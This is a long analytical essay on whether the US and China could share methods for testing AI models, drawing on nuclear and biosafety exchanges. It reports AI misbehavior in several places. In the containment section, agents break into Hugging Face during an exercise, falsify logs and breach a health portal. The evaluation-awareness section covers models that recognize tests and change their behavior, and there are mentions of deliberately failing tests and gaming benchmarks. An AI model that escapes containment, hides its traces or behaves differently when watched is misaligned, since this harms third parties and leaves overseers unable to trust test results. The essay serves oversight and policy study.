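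Fear of leaks did more to limit the programs than to end them. It kept visitors out of buildings in Russia and kept warhead safety off the agenda with China, which reduced what the exchanges could achieve even in good years.

### The programs nobody described

Much of this history comes from people who ran the programs. Hecker founded one of them, and Sandia staff wrote two of the main accounts of the work with China. The man who led the IAEA's side of the inspection project wrote its history, and veterans of the Russian exchange supplied most of what is public about the warhead workshops. They know things that no outsider could, but they also have reason to think their time was well spent. Their statements are most useful when they don't help their case, such as Hecker's admission that he is not sure how much China's weapons complex adopted. The auditors had no program to defend, but Congress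 had asked them to look for weaknesses, so they said less about what went right.

Governments also limit what the public can read about the exchanges. Danny Stillman, a Los Alamos scientist who toured Lop Nur in 1990, wrote a book arguing that China had made important advances in nuclear weapons without espionage. He submitted it for government review in January 2000, and in June 2003, according to CRS, he was still suing for permission to publish it. He reportedly believed officials were blocking it for political reasons. As a result, Americans could not read a full account by one of the few people who had seen the Chinese sites during the years when they argued most about Chinese spying.

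Exchanges that officials refused are harder to find than those they approved. China's request for help with warhead locks is known largely because Agnew told stories about his travels. Other refused requests may be recorded only in classified memos.

The largest gap in the published record may be the cooperation between Russian and Chinese weapons institutes. It has lasted longer than any of the American laboratory programs, but nobody has published an account of what the two sides kept from each other. Hecker and his colleagues had to search Russian publications for signs of it. One of the clearest pieces of evidence is a letter that the head of China's weapons academy sent in June 2020 with medical supplies for Russia's nuclear cities. The letter mentioned their long and continuing cooperation.

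## The US–China talks on testing AI models

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but no regular meetings followed. The two governments took up the subject again in 2026 as part of trade diplomacy. They first discussed keeping powerful models away from criminals, then agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. An American official did not publicly add model testing to these topics until November.

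### From Beijing to Shenzhen

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, banks were hurrying to repair their software because Mythos, a new model from the American company Anthropic, had exposed serious flaws in it. According to AsiaOne, the Treasury was working with the eleven largest American banks on the repairs. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the United States would put "US best practices, US values" into AI and then spread them to the world. That sounds more like teaching than exchange, and a Chinese official would have little reason to want it.

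Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that some former American officials expected the talks to give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. American weapons scientists had gained this kind of insight from their visits to Lop Nur and their conversations about Chinese warheads, and Chinese officials probably remember this.

On 20 September Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed trade and AI in New York, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Later that week Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)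 lists two results: a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua used "artificial intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain.

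Xinhua's report did not mention testing. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before their release. The Straits Times reported that he also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

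The next summit took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips. Beijing had threatened countermeasures. The Treasury, whose secretary leads the AI talks for the United States, had helped write the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Before the rule came out, China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in favor of dialogue, had accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while limiting technology exports to China.

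Global Times (2026) reported that in Shenzhen Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Its account does not mention testing either, so the promise of an exchange on testing rests mainly on Bessent's speech. He said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

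UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next AI dialogue would be on 27 November and that officials were still settling the agenda and participants. It is unclear whether the meeting took place on that date, who attended, or what came of it. Two days before, Washington had announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on China, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.

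Holding the AI dialogue inside the trade talks helps because Bessent and He already meet often and can reach their presidents quickly, but it also means a tariff dispute could stop the AI work. The smallpox inspections continued through the crisis of 2014 partly because the WHO ran them, whereas the AI talks have no outside sponsor.

### Who would do the work

Finance officials and trade negotiators do not test AI models. The obvious American body for that work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that works with companies on testing. Its nearest Chinese counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, set up in 2025 to link existing universities and research institutes. Published accounts of the summits do not describe a role for either body. Ten days before the November date, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but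 Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not identify who would staff the incident channel.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Voice of America that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work at existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. He also thought each government would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without them, officials in either country might only hear of an escape through the press.

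Who staffs the talks matters because the nuclear exchanges depended on people who understood the questions they were asked. When Sandia needed to know about Russian plutonium cores, Rady Ilkaev could tell which questions the container design depended on. If a trade official were asked how a laboratory tests a model, the official would have to refuse to answer or pass the question to someone who could make the same kind of judgment.

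### What rivals could exchange

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, considers whether joint research might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. It finds that shared protocols and ways of verifying claims about AI may be suitable areas for cooperation.

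RAND gave similar advice the same year, favoring risk management protocols and incident reporting over technical help. A protocol can require a developer to test for a danger, record the result and have someone outside the project review it, without explaining how to make a model better at hacking. But two laboratories can follow the same protocol and reach opposite answers if one of them is bad at testing.

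The legal scholar Gilad Abiri made a similar proposal for the official talks in his Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). He argues that the talks should next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. The governments could compare lists of duties without showing each other a test. The comparison would also reveal whether either side enforces any such duties.

Incident reporting looks easier, but its advocates disagree slightly about its purpose. Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an AI agent (a model that takes actions on its own) gaining unauthorized access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce more warnings, and a rival would learn something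 from each one about what a company's models can do, while some of the warnings under Chan's might come too late to help.

Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks with AI. Accidents are much easier to report, because a government that has launched an attack will not announce it. A government that suspects an attack may also treat the other's notice of an "accident" as a cover story. Any warning would therefore need enough detail to be believable without helping the recipient repeat the attack.

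The engineers of the 1988 nuclear test experiment solved a similar problem by filtering out the part of the signal that the measurement did not need. An incident notice could similarly give the time, the systems affected and the traces to look for, but leave out the model's instructions and tools. Triolo told VOA that the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasted would depend on how sensitive information was protected.

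Exchanging the testing tools themselves would be harder, because software that checks whether a model can hack is close to hacking software. Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that were trained with sensitive data and can hack, according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). Depending on how China words the rules, a Chinese institute might need permission to send its best tests to an American one.

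The analysts have modest expectations. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship allows. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes both sides wary. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic short-term goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. If either is right, engineers from the two countries are unlikely to compare testing methods.

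### One test taken apart

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network. The attack runs on a cyber range, an artificial network built for such exercises. The institute has published how long the task would take a human expert, how many attempts a model had, and how many succeeded. It has not published the range or the details of its elicitation, the methods it uses to draw out a model's full abilities.

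Most of these parts have a rough counterpart in the exchanges described earlier:

| Part of the test | Published? | Nearest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of attack and number of steps | Yes | The idea of a coded lock, without a design |
| Time a human expert would need | Yes | The agreed limits in an information barrier, such as 2 kilograms of plutonium |
| Number of attempts | Yes | The sampling plan of the Trilateral Initiative |
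| Number of successes | Yes | The red or green light |
| The range | No | The inspector's choice, kept secret until the last minute |
| Elicitation details | No | The methods that advisers first wanted cut from the bird flu papers |

A reader can't interpret the result without knowing the number of attempts. A model that can complete the attack one time in four will still fail ten times in a row about 6 percent of the time, so no successes in ten attempts is weak evidence of safety. A foreign government that knows the number of attempts can judge the strength of the evidence for itself.

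Elicitation matters even more, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a model must complete all 32 steps of the attack and has the same chance of succeeding at each one, whatever happened before. At 90 percent per step, it finishes in about 3 percent of attempts. At 95 percent it finishes in 19 percent, and at 98 percent in just over half. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can sometimes retry, so these are not estimates for any actual model. But they show how slightly better tools or instructions could make a seemingly harmless model look alarming.

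Elicitation is the skill a weaker testing body would most want to learn and the riskiest to teach, because making a model more reliable at attacking an artificial network probably makes it more reliable at attacking a real one. Much of the skill is presumably also tacit, like the knowledge Chinese engineers could not get from an article about warhead locks.

The range is sensitive for another reason. A developer who had it could train its model on it, so that the model passed or failed as the developer wanted. One hoping to avoid restrictions might prefer it to fail. The Americans at Sarov had similarly protected their video check by using objects that nobody could have predicted. The weaknesses placed in the range for the model to find are less of a worry, because a tester can build them from flaws that are already public.

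Publishing the success count without the range means outsiders have to trust the result, just as an inspector who sees only a green light has to trust the machine. The inspection engineers addressed part of this problem by letting the inspector watch the machine measure a certified source whose contents everyone knew.

Testing bodies could try something similar with a model that anyone can download. Each institute would test the model on its own private range, and they would compare results. If the British range showed frequent success and a Chinese one showed none, the two sides would know that one of the tests was weak, and neither would have to reveal its range. The method would have the same limit as the plutonium dioxide at Sarov, because good results on an older public model would not guarantee good results on the most capable secret one. The institutes would also learn that their results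 differed but not why, and the explanation would probably involve elicitation.

### Keeping a test contained

The closest match is containment, which does not affect the score. A test range has to keep the model inside, much as a high-containment laboratory has to keep a virus inside. Both involve deliberately working with something dangerous to understand it, and an escape from either can harm people in countries that had no say in the work.

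Models from more than one developer reached real systems during evaluations in 2026. VOA, citing Reuters, describes an incident in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A channel between only the US and China would not have warned Australia.

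These events give each government a selfish reason to want the other's tests contained. If a Chinese laboratory ran a hacking test on a badly isolated network, the first victim might be an American hospital, and American officials might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. The early supporters of warhead locks similarly feared that one side might misread the other's accident.

The two sides could share many safety methods while revealing little about their models. They could discuss how to confirm that a test range has no route to the internet, how to keep logs where the model cannot alter them, and who has the authority to stop a test. They could also agree on what counts as an escape by a model. A tester can give this advice without disclosing test results, just as an expert on air filters can give advice without discussing the virus a lab is studying.

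Biosafety laboratories choose their precautions to suit the work as well as the microbe, and the same approach applies to testing AI models. A model that answers questions in a chat window is less dangerous than the same model with hacking tools, hours of running time and its usual refusals switched off. Testers deliberately create the more dangerous conditions to see the most the model can do. The isolation should therefore depend on the test, and a developer that relied only on a model's published safety rating would isolate it too little.

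Some details would still have to stay private. A laboratory would not want to describe the flaw that let a model escape until it had fixed it, and perhaps not even then if other companies had the same flaw. But it could send a warning first and explain the flaw later. The incident channel would also inform testing practice, because both sides would learn from each reported escape which precautions had failed.

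Sharing safety advice would not prove that anyone followed it. GAO's auditors found a gate open at a Russian site that had good American locks, and the Wuhan institute's training records could not show what its staff did every day. An outsider might be able to inspect a test range between tests, when no model was running, as the WHO does with the smallpox laboratories during maintenance shutdowns. Neither government has publicly proposed this.

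Better containment could also encourage riskier work, because a developer that trusts its test range may test abilities it would otherwise have left alone. Warhead locks drew the same objection. But the laboratories already run such tests, which is why the incidents of 2026 happened. The objection would be a good reason for caution if they were still hesitating.

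## Where the comparison with AI evaluation breaks down

Advice on containing an AI test is easy to share because it can leave out the test itself. The questions, scoring and elicitation methods are harder to share, and the nuclear precedents fit them less well. Nuclear exchanges mostly dealt with government-owned physical objects that changed slowly. An AI test consists of information, companies own most of the models, and both tests and models can be out of date within months.

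### What the scholars dispute

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. Most concern international security, new international agencies or domestic safety rules.

Kaushik, Klyman and Piliero, and Sepasspour point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Stewart stresses that software is hard to detect. Other critics note that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on, and that no event has made the danger of AI plain to everyone, as the bombing of Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons.

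Hatz accepts most of these differences but still defends the comparison. She thinks nuclear history gives people a vocabulary for discussing rivalry, widens the range of policies they will consider, and offers warnings. She also considers it useful to discover that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Some of the scholars she reviews go further. Baker argues that checking an AI treaty might be no harder than checking nuclear arms agreements if inspectors concentrate on hardware such as computer chips.

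Hatz makes a good case for studying nuclear history but a weak one for copying it. Her sample leans toward defenders of the comparison, since she looked for works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear record. Of these, Ding's study of warhead locks and other safety devices deals most directly with rivals sharing safety methods. He concludes that complex methods require trust and close technical contact, which is probably true for AI too. But the methods he studied protected a weapon, while an AI test may itself be dangerous.

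### A test can teach what it measures

Knowing how a plutonium store is fenced doesn't help someone design a warhead. But a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon has to include questions about making one, along with an answer key, so anyone who steals the test gets information on the subject that experts have already checked.

A developer could also use the test to make a model more dangerous. RAND notes that a test of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks could be used to train that ability into it. Training requires a way to tell better answers from worse ones, and the scoring program provides it. Bucknall and colleagues point out that even a developer who never trains on the test can use it to track progress toward a dangerous ability.

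Elicitation is sensitive partly because one technique can work on many models. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks. This is useful to testers, and some developers now include it in the standing instructions of their reasoning models.

The bird flu papers are a closer precedent for AI evaluation than any of the nuclear exchanges, because the same details made them both useful and dangerous. But health agencies needed to know the mutations, while a government can act on the result of an AI test without seeing the questions, as long as it trusts the people or the machine that ran the test.

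Some tests are also much less dangerous to share than others. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could work together on testing whether models produce false or biased content. They also expect sharing software for running tests, such as Britain's Inspect framework, to avoid most of the risks of sharing the tests themselves. This work would let engineers from the two countries get to know each other, as joint work on basic physics did for scientists at the American and Russian laboratories, but it would do little about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

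### A test loses value once developers know it

A detector that finds plutonium at a factory gate will keep finding it no matter how many people know how it works, but an AI test can stop working once its questions reach a model's training data, because the model may repeat memorized answers.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives some of the clearest evidence. The researchers studied four base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. They gave each model some solved examples and one question from a well-known test, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test word for word, with the correct answers. One reproduced a spelling mistake ("examble") from a programming problem.

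The researchers tried this with 20 tests. Baidu's model reproduced 96 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with their reference solutions. They then recalculated each model's average score, giving no credit for any question it had reproduced:

| Base model | Original average | Average with no credit for leaked questions |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
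| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Tencent Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

The model with the best original score fell to last place. The method is harsh, since a model might have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. Two of the four models hardly changed, which suggests that developers can keep most test questions out of their training data if they try.

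The researchers also found subtler signs in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a finished model, using tasks with hidden scoring rules. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but set no limits on the voices. When they asked the model to list its instructions, it gave the exact range of notes that the hidden rules allowed for each voice. In ordinary attempts at 63 tasks, it stated apparent hidden rules in nine, compared with one for the earlier Kimi K3. An automatic judge made these counts, so some may be wrong.

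All of these models come from Chinese companies, but the problem is older and not limited to them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that models did worse on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, when researchers reworded the questions.

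A leaked test is hard to withdraw. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that even if a developer deletes the original questions, reworded versions and fragments of solutions may remain and lead a model to the answer. In a controlled experiment, *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that a single copy of a mathematics test in the training data could reduce a model's errors below what they would have been without memorization. But the models were tiny by current standards, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

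Contamination can make a government overestimate or underestimate a model's capabilities. A model that has memorized the answers to a test looks more capable than it is, although a model that can recite correct answers about weapons is also dangerous. A developer can also train a model to fail the questions, which makes it look less capable than it is.

One answer is to keep writing new questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes FLAME, a system that generates new test problems from source material. The researchers hid part of each problem and asked three leading models to guess it. The models guessed right much less often than with existing tests, which suggests they had not memorized the new problems. Two governments could share a generator like this while keeping the questions private. That might work for mathematics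 or general knowledge, but a program that writes good questions about making pathogens would be at least as sensitive as the questions.

### Theft without a missing object

A good inventory shows when a container of plutonium is missing. A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a thief can copy these without removing the originals, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. A company that publishes the weights cannot recall them. Hatz notes that this risk has no direct nuclear parallel.

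Germs are a closer comparison, because AI companies can protect their weights much as laboratories protect germs, mainly by controlling who has access to them. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could develop common standards for protecting weights, as they already have for encryption, and that each country could then build its own protection and keep the details secret. This is probably the nearest AI equivalent of the work on guards and alarms in Russia. Nobody would have to show a model to a rival, but the experts would have to avoid discussing weaknesses in systems already in use.

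Other scholars would control the chips that developers need to train powerful models. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues favor this approach because chips are physical objects and only a few companies make the advanced ones. They also acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that controlling chips does less good once trained weights are public. A rival that counted a country's chips would learn little about what a particular model can do.

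### Secrets that belong to companies

The companies that own most advanced AI models may not want to show them to a rival government, even if their own government has agreed to it. Pfizer was similarly reluctant to let in Russian visitors in 1994.

Cooperation can also be easier because companies own the models. Google let Singapore's AI safety institute test one of its models in the experiment that Trask and colleagues describe, and this did not require a treaty. But Singapore's government is friendly, and a company would probably want its own government's approval before letting a Chinese institute do the same.

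AI also has no equivalent of Restricted Data, the legal category that covers nuclear weapons information. The main exception is where the two subjects overlap, since a test question about warhead design, together with its correct answer, could be Restricted Data even if a company's staff wrote it. No comparable rule makes a question about viruses or hacking secret from the moment someone writes it.

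Biology has managed without such a rule, but this made things harder for the bird flu advisers, who had no system for giving details only to selected scientists. Testing bodies could run into this problem more often because they routinely deal with dangerous questions. Without a clear rule, cautious company lawyers may also forbid harmless conversations.

A new secrecy law might not solve the problem. Hatz reports that historians of the early nuclear age disagree about how much secrecy achieved. Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even security as strict as Los Alamos's would not keep the key ideas of AI from rivals for long. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can also damage the trust on which cooperation depends. Companies could follow the narrower model of the American–Russian agreement on warhead safety and promise by contract to protect whatever the other side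 marks as sensitive, but a court in one country might have little power over an institute in the other.

### A lead of months

According to Hecker, the United States led the world in every field involved when it began nuclear cooperation with China, which was a latecomer. A few conversations could not have erased that lead. Most of the warhead designs behind the 1990s discussions with Russia were mature, and a better way to transport a warhead did not change which country was ahead.

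The American lead in AI is much shorter. RAND accepts that China's researchers will probably discover most of the same techniques eventually, but argues that a lead of even a few months could be important, especially if progress speeds up. If so, an elicitation method that saves a competitor several weeks is worth guarding. This argument against sharing is stronger than most that American officials made about alarms and seals.

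It is hard to say how long the American lead is, because estimates usually rest on test scores, which contamination can distort. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared results on 89 familiar programming tasks with results on slightly altered versions. The success rate of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent, and that of Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8 to 68.0 percent. Scores on the familiar tasks alone might therefore make these models seem closer to the best American ones than they are. But the comparison did not include American models, whose scores might have fallen just as far.

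Exchanges can work better when the two sides are close in capability. The American and Russian laboratories worked well together partly because each had something to teach the other, which was less true of the American and Chinese weapons programs. RAND suggested in January 2025 that the United States could learn from China's experience with incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations then required in some form. Exchanges on nontechnical subjects like this are also the least likely to shorten anyone's lead.

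### Five years for a building

The Beijing nuclear security center took about five years from signing to opening. AI tests that took that long to agree on would probably be outdated before anyone used them.

AI evaluation materials can go out of date quickly. A 2025 collection of transcripts for checking whether models can recognize tests needed updating by the following year. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) replaced most of it, partly to include the tests that companies now run on their newest models. It also found that questions chosen because they worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. Technical advice may therefore age almost as quickly as the tests.

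Legal agreements and code review can also cause delays. Trask and colleagues say these, not the extra computing, are now the main obstacle to running a test that protects both sides' secrets. They were working with friendly organizations, whereas American and Chinese officials would have to agree on the same matters with much less trust.

But an exchange can begin without a dedicated building. The first explosion of the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment came only three months after the agreement was signed, although it followed years of argument over how to measure explosions. The Beijing center also teaches a method for finding weak points in a site's defenses that stays useful as sensors improve. Testing bodies could similarly agree on how to report the number of attempts a model had, which would still matter for future models.

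### Models that recognize a test

A warhead gives off the same radiation whether or not an inspector is watching, but an AI model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Researchers have therefore begun to measure how well models detect tests, an ability they call evaluation awareness.

Li and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use and asked 12 models which was which. They measured the chance that a model, given one record of each kind, would rate the test as more test-like. Random guessing would give 50 percent. The models scored between 76 and 89 percent, and among those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest did best.

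These scores probably overstate what models notice unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly. Some models may also have been reacting to style. Which model produced a real conversation accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in ratings, and all the judges rated conversations with one Claude model as the most genuine.

Whether a model recognizes a test matters only if that changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models. The model took more covert actions when researchers suppressed its reasoning about whether it was being tested, and fewer when they added such reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which awareness made a Chinese model refuse more requests and another in which it had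 little effect on several models.

*SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, including controlling simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the attempts in which its written reasoning showed suspicion of a test, compared with 39 percent of the others. If suspicion caused this difference, a tester whose tests always aroused suspicion would report 24 percent when the rate in real use might be 39. But the suspicious attempts may have differed in other ways, and *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one case, a model reasoned that it was in a simulation and that the right answer might be to refuse, but it carried out the unsafe instruction, partly because it guessed that this was the expected response.

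*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found signs of evaluation awareness in less than 5 percent of the reasoning of 11 of 15 models under every condition. That is somewhat reassuring, but Li and colleagues warn that a model can recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so these counts are only a minimum.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also reports that when researchers trained models on artificial documents describing how tests are designed, the models scored better on safety tests without mentioning in their reasoning that they were being tested. Sharing a protocol could therefore distort later results even if it describes a test without giving its questions, which seems among the safest things two governments could exchange. If the governments published a protocol like this, it could reach the training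 data of the models it was meant to test. The effect might be small, since the researchers concentrated such documents in training and a few public protocols would be a tiny part of an ordinary training set.

A shared test could also give two governments the same false assurance. If each used its own private test, a model that recognized one might still reveal a problem in the other.

Nuclear and biological inspectors also had to deal with staged behavior, but people did the staging, and inspectors could make it harder with surprise or random choices. AI developers can try to make a test harder to recognize by taking a real conversation, removing the last answer or the last several messages, and having the new model write its own. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remained even after they replaced nine messages, so a new model may still notice something odd.

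### A red or green light for AI

An information barrier measures a secret warhead and shows inspectors only whether it passes. A similar device for AI would run a secret test on a secret model and release only the result. *TRUCE* (2024) proposed that either a trusted third party run the test or the two sides use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into.

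In 2024, OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software, tested an enclave with Anthropic and the British institute. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) explains that both the old GPT-2 model and the biology questions used in the test were already public. Like the unclassified plutonium samples at Sarov, these materials let the partners try out the system without risking a secret.

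Trask and colleagues then used the method on a model and a test that were both private. Most of them work for Google, which supplied the model and the computer, or for OpenMined. The procedure has four main steps:

1. One side rents a computer with special chips. Each chip contains a secret number from the manufacturer, which it uses to sign a digital fingerprint of the software running on the computer.
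2. Both sides check the signature and the fingerprint. If the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on, they go ahead.
3. The company sends the model and the tester sends the questions, both encrypted. The computer decrypts them only inside the enclave.
4. The enclave runs the test, releases the result to whoever the two sides have chosen, and shuts down.

Either side can hide parts of its program from the other, but the enclave must then guarantee that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

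AVERI, a research institute that checks AI systems, ran the main test on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve in the AILuminate safety test that no model had ever processed. Singapore's institute ran a separate test with its own questions. The enclave protected the tester's secrets as well as the owner's, whereas most warhead inspection equipment needed to protect only the owner's because both sides knew the limits it checked.

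The experiment did not produce a device that rivals could use. Part of Google's code could not be inspected and was not limited to the approved list. Changing it would have taken too much engineering work, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders could not rebuild all the software to confirm the fingerprint. Google's services also signed and checked the report that was meant to show the enclave was genuine, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge requires more trust in Google.

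A Chinese institute would have less reason to accept such terms. It would have to trust Google, Intel and Nvidia, all American companies. Enclave designers assume that the chip maker and the cloud company will not conspire against the user, but a rival government would fear that they might. Under Washington's new limits on remote access to advanced chips, a Chinese company might also need American permission to use the computer. No one can check a modern processor part by part, as they could the simple modules of the Sarov device, and the manufacturer keeps the processor's innermost software secret.

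Other researchers have similar doubts about the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the technical problem "nearly solved in theory" for basic tests, but says existing hardware may not be secure enough for use between countries. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that existing enclaves have known weaknesses that could leak information, and that checking one chip may reveal too little about a model that needs many. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes special hardware that would reveal only the final result to either side, but the two countries would still have to agree on who made it.

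The enclave also relied on AVERI's staff to decrypt the model's answers and judge them. This was acceptable for a partner Google trusted, but a correct answer to a question about biological weapons is itself dangerous, and a rival's tester should not see it. A device that gave only a yes or no would need an automatic grader inside the enclave, and both sides would have to trust that grader without seeing the answers it judged. The engineers who built warhead barriers found that hiding the data made ordinary faults much harder to trace, and the same would be true of faults in the grader.

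Like a warhead inspector, who has to confirm that the object in the container is a real warhead, an AI tester also has to confirm that the model in the enclave is the one the company will release. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that developers often change a model between the outside test and its release. An enclave could check whether two copies are identical. Outsiders could also repeat the test on the released version to see whether the results are close.

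The two sides would also need to limit and record the number of runs. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which one leading laboratory tested 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking and published only the best. A company that wanted to look safe could similarly run one version after another until the device showed a green light. The device would keep every question secret, but the company would still learn which versions pass.

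The hardest tests may not fit in an enclave. A list of questions is easy to send to a sealed computer, but the British institute's simulated 32-step cyberattack needs a whole artificial network. Testers also improve their elicitation by watching where a model fails, and if they cannot watch, they may miss abilities that a less cautious user would find. An enclave would not stop a model from recognizing a test either, so it could confirm that the right model had answered the right questions, but not that the model would behave the same way in real use.
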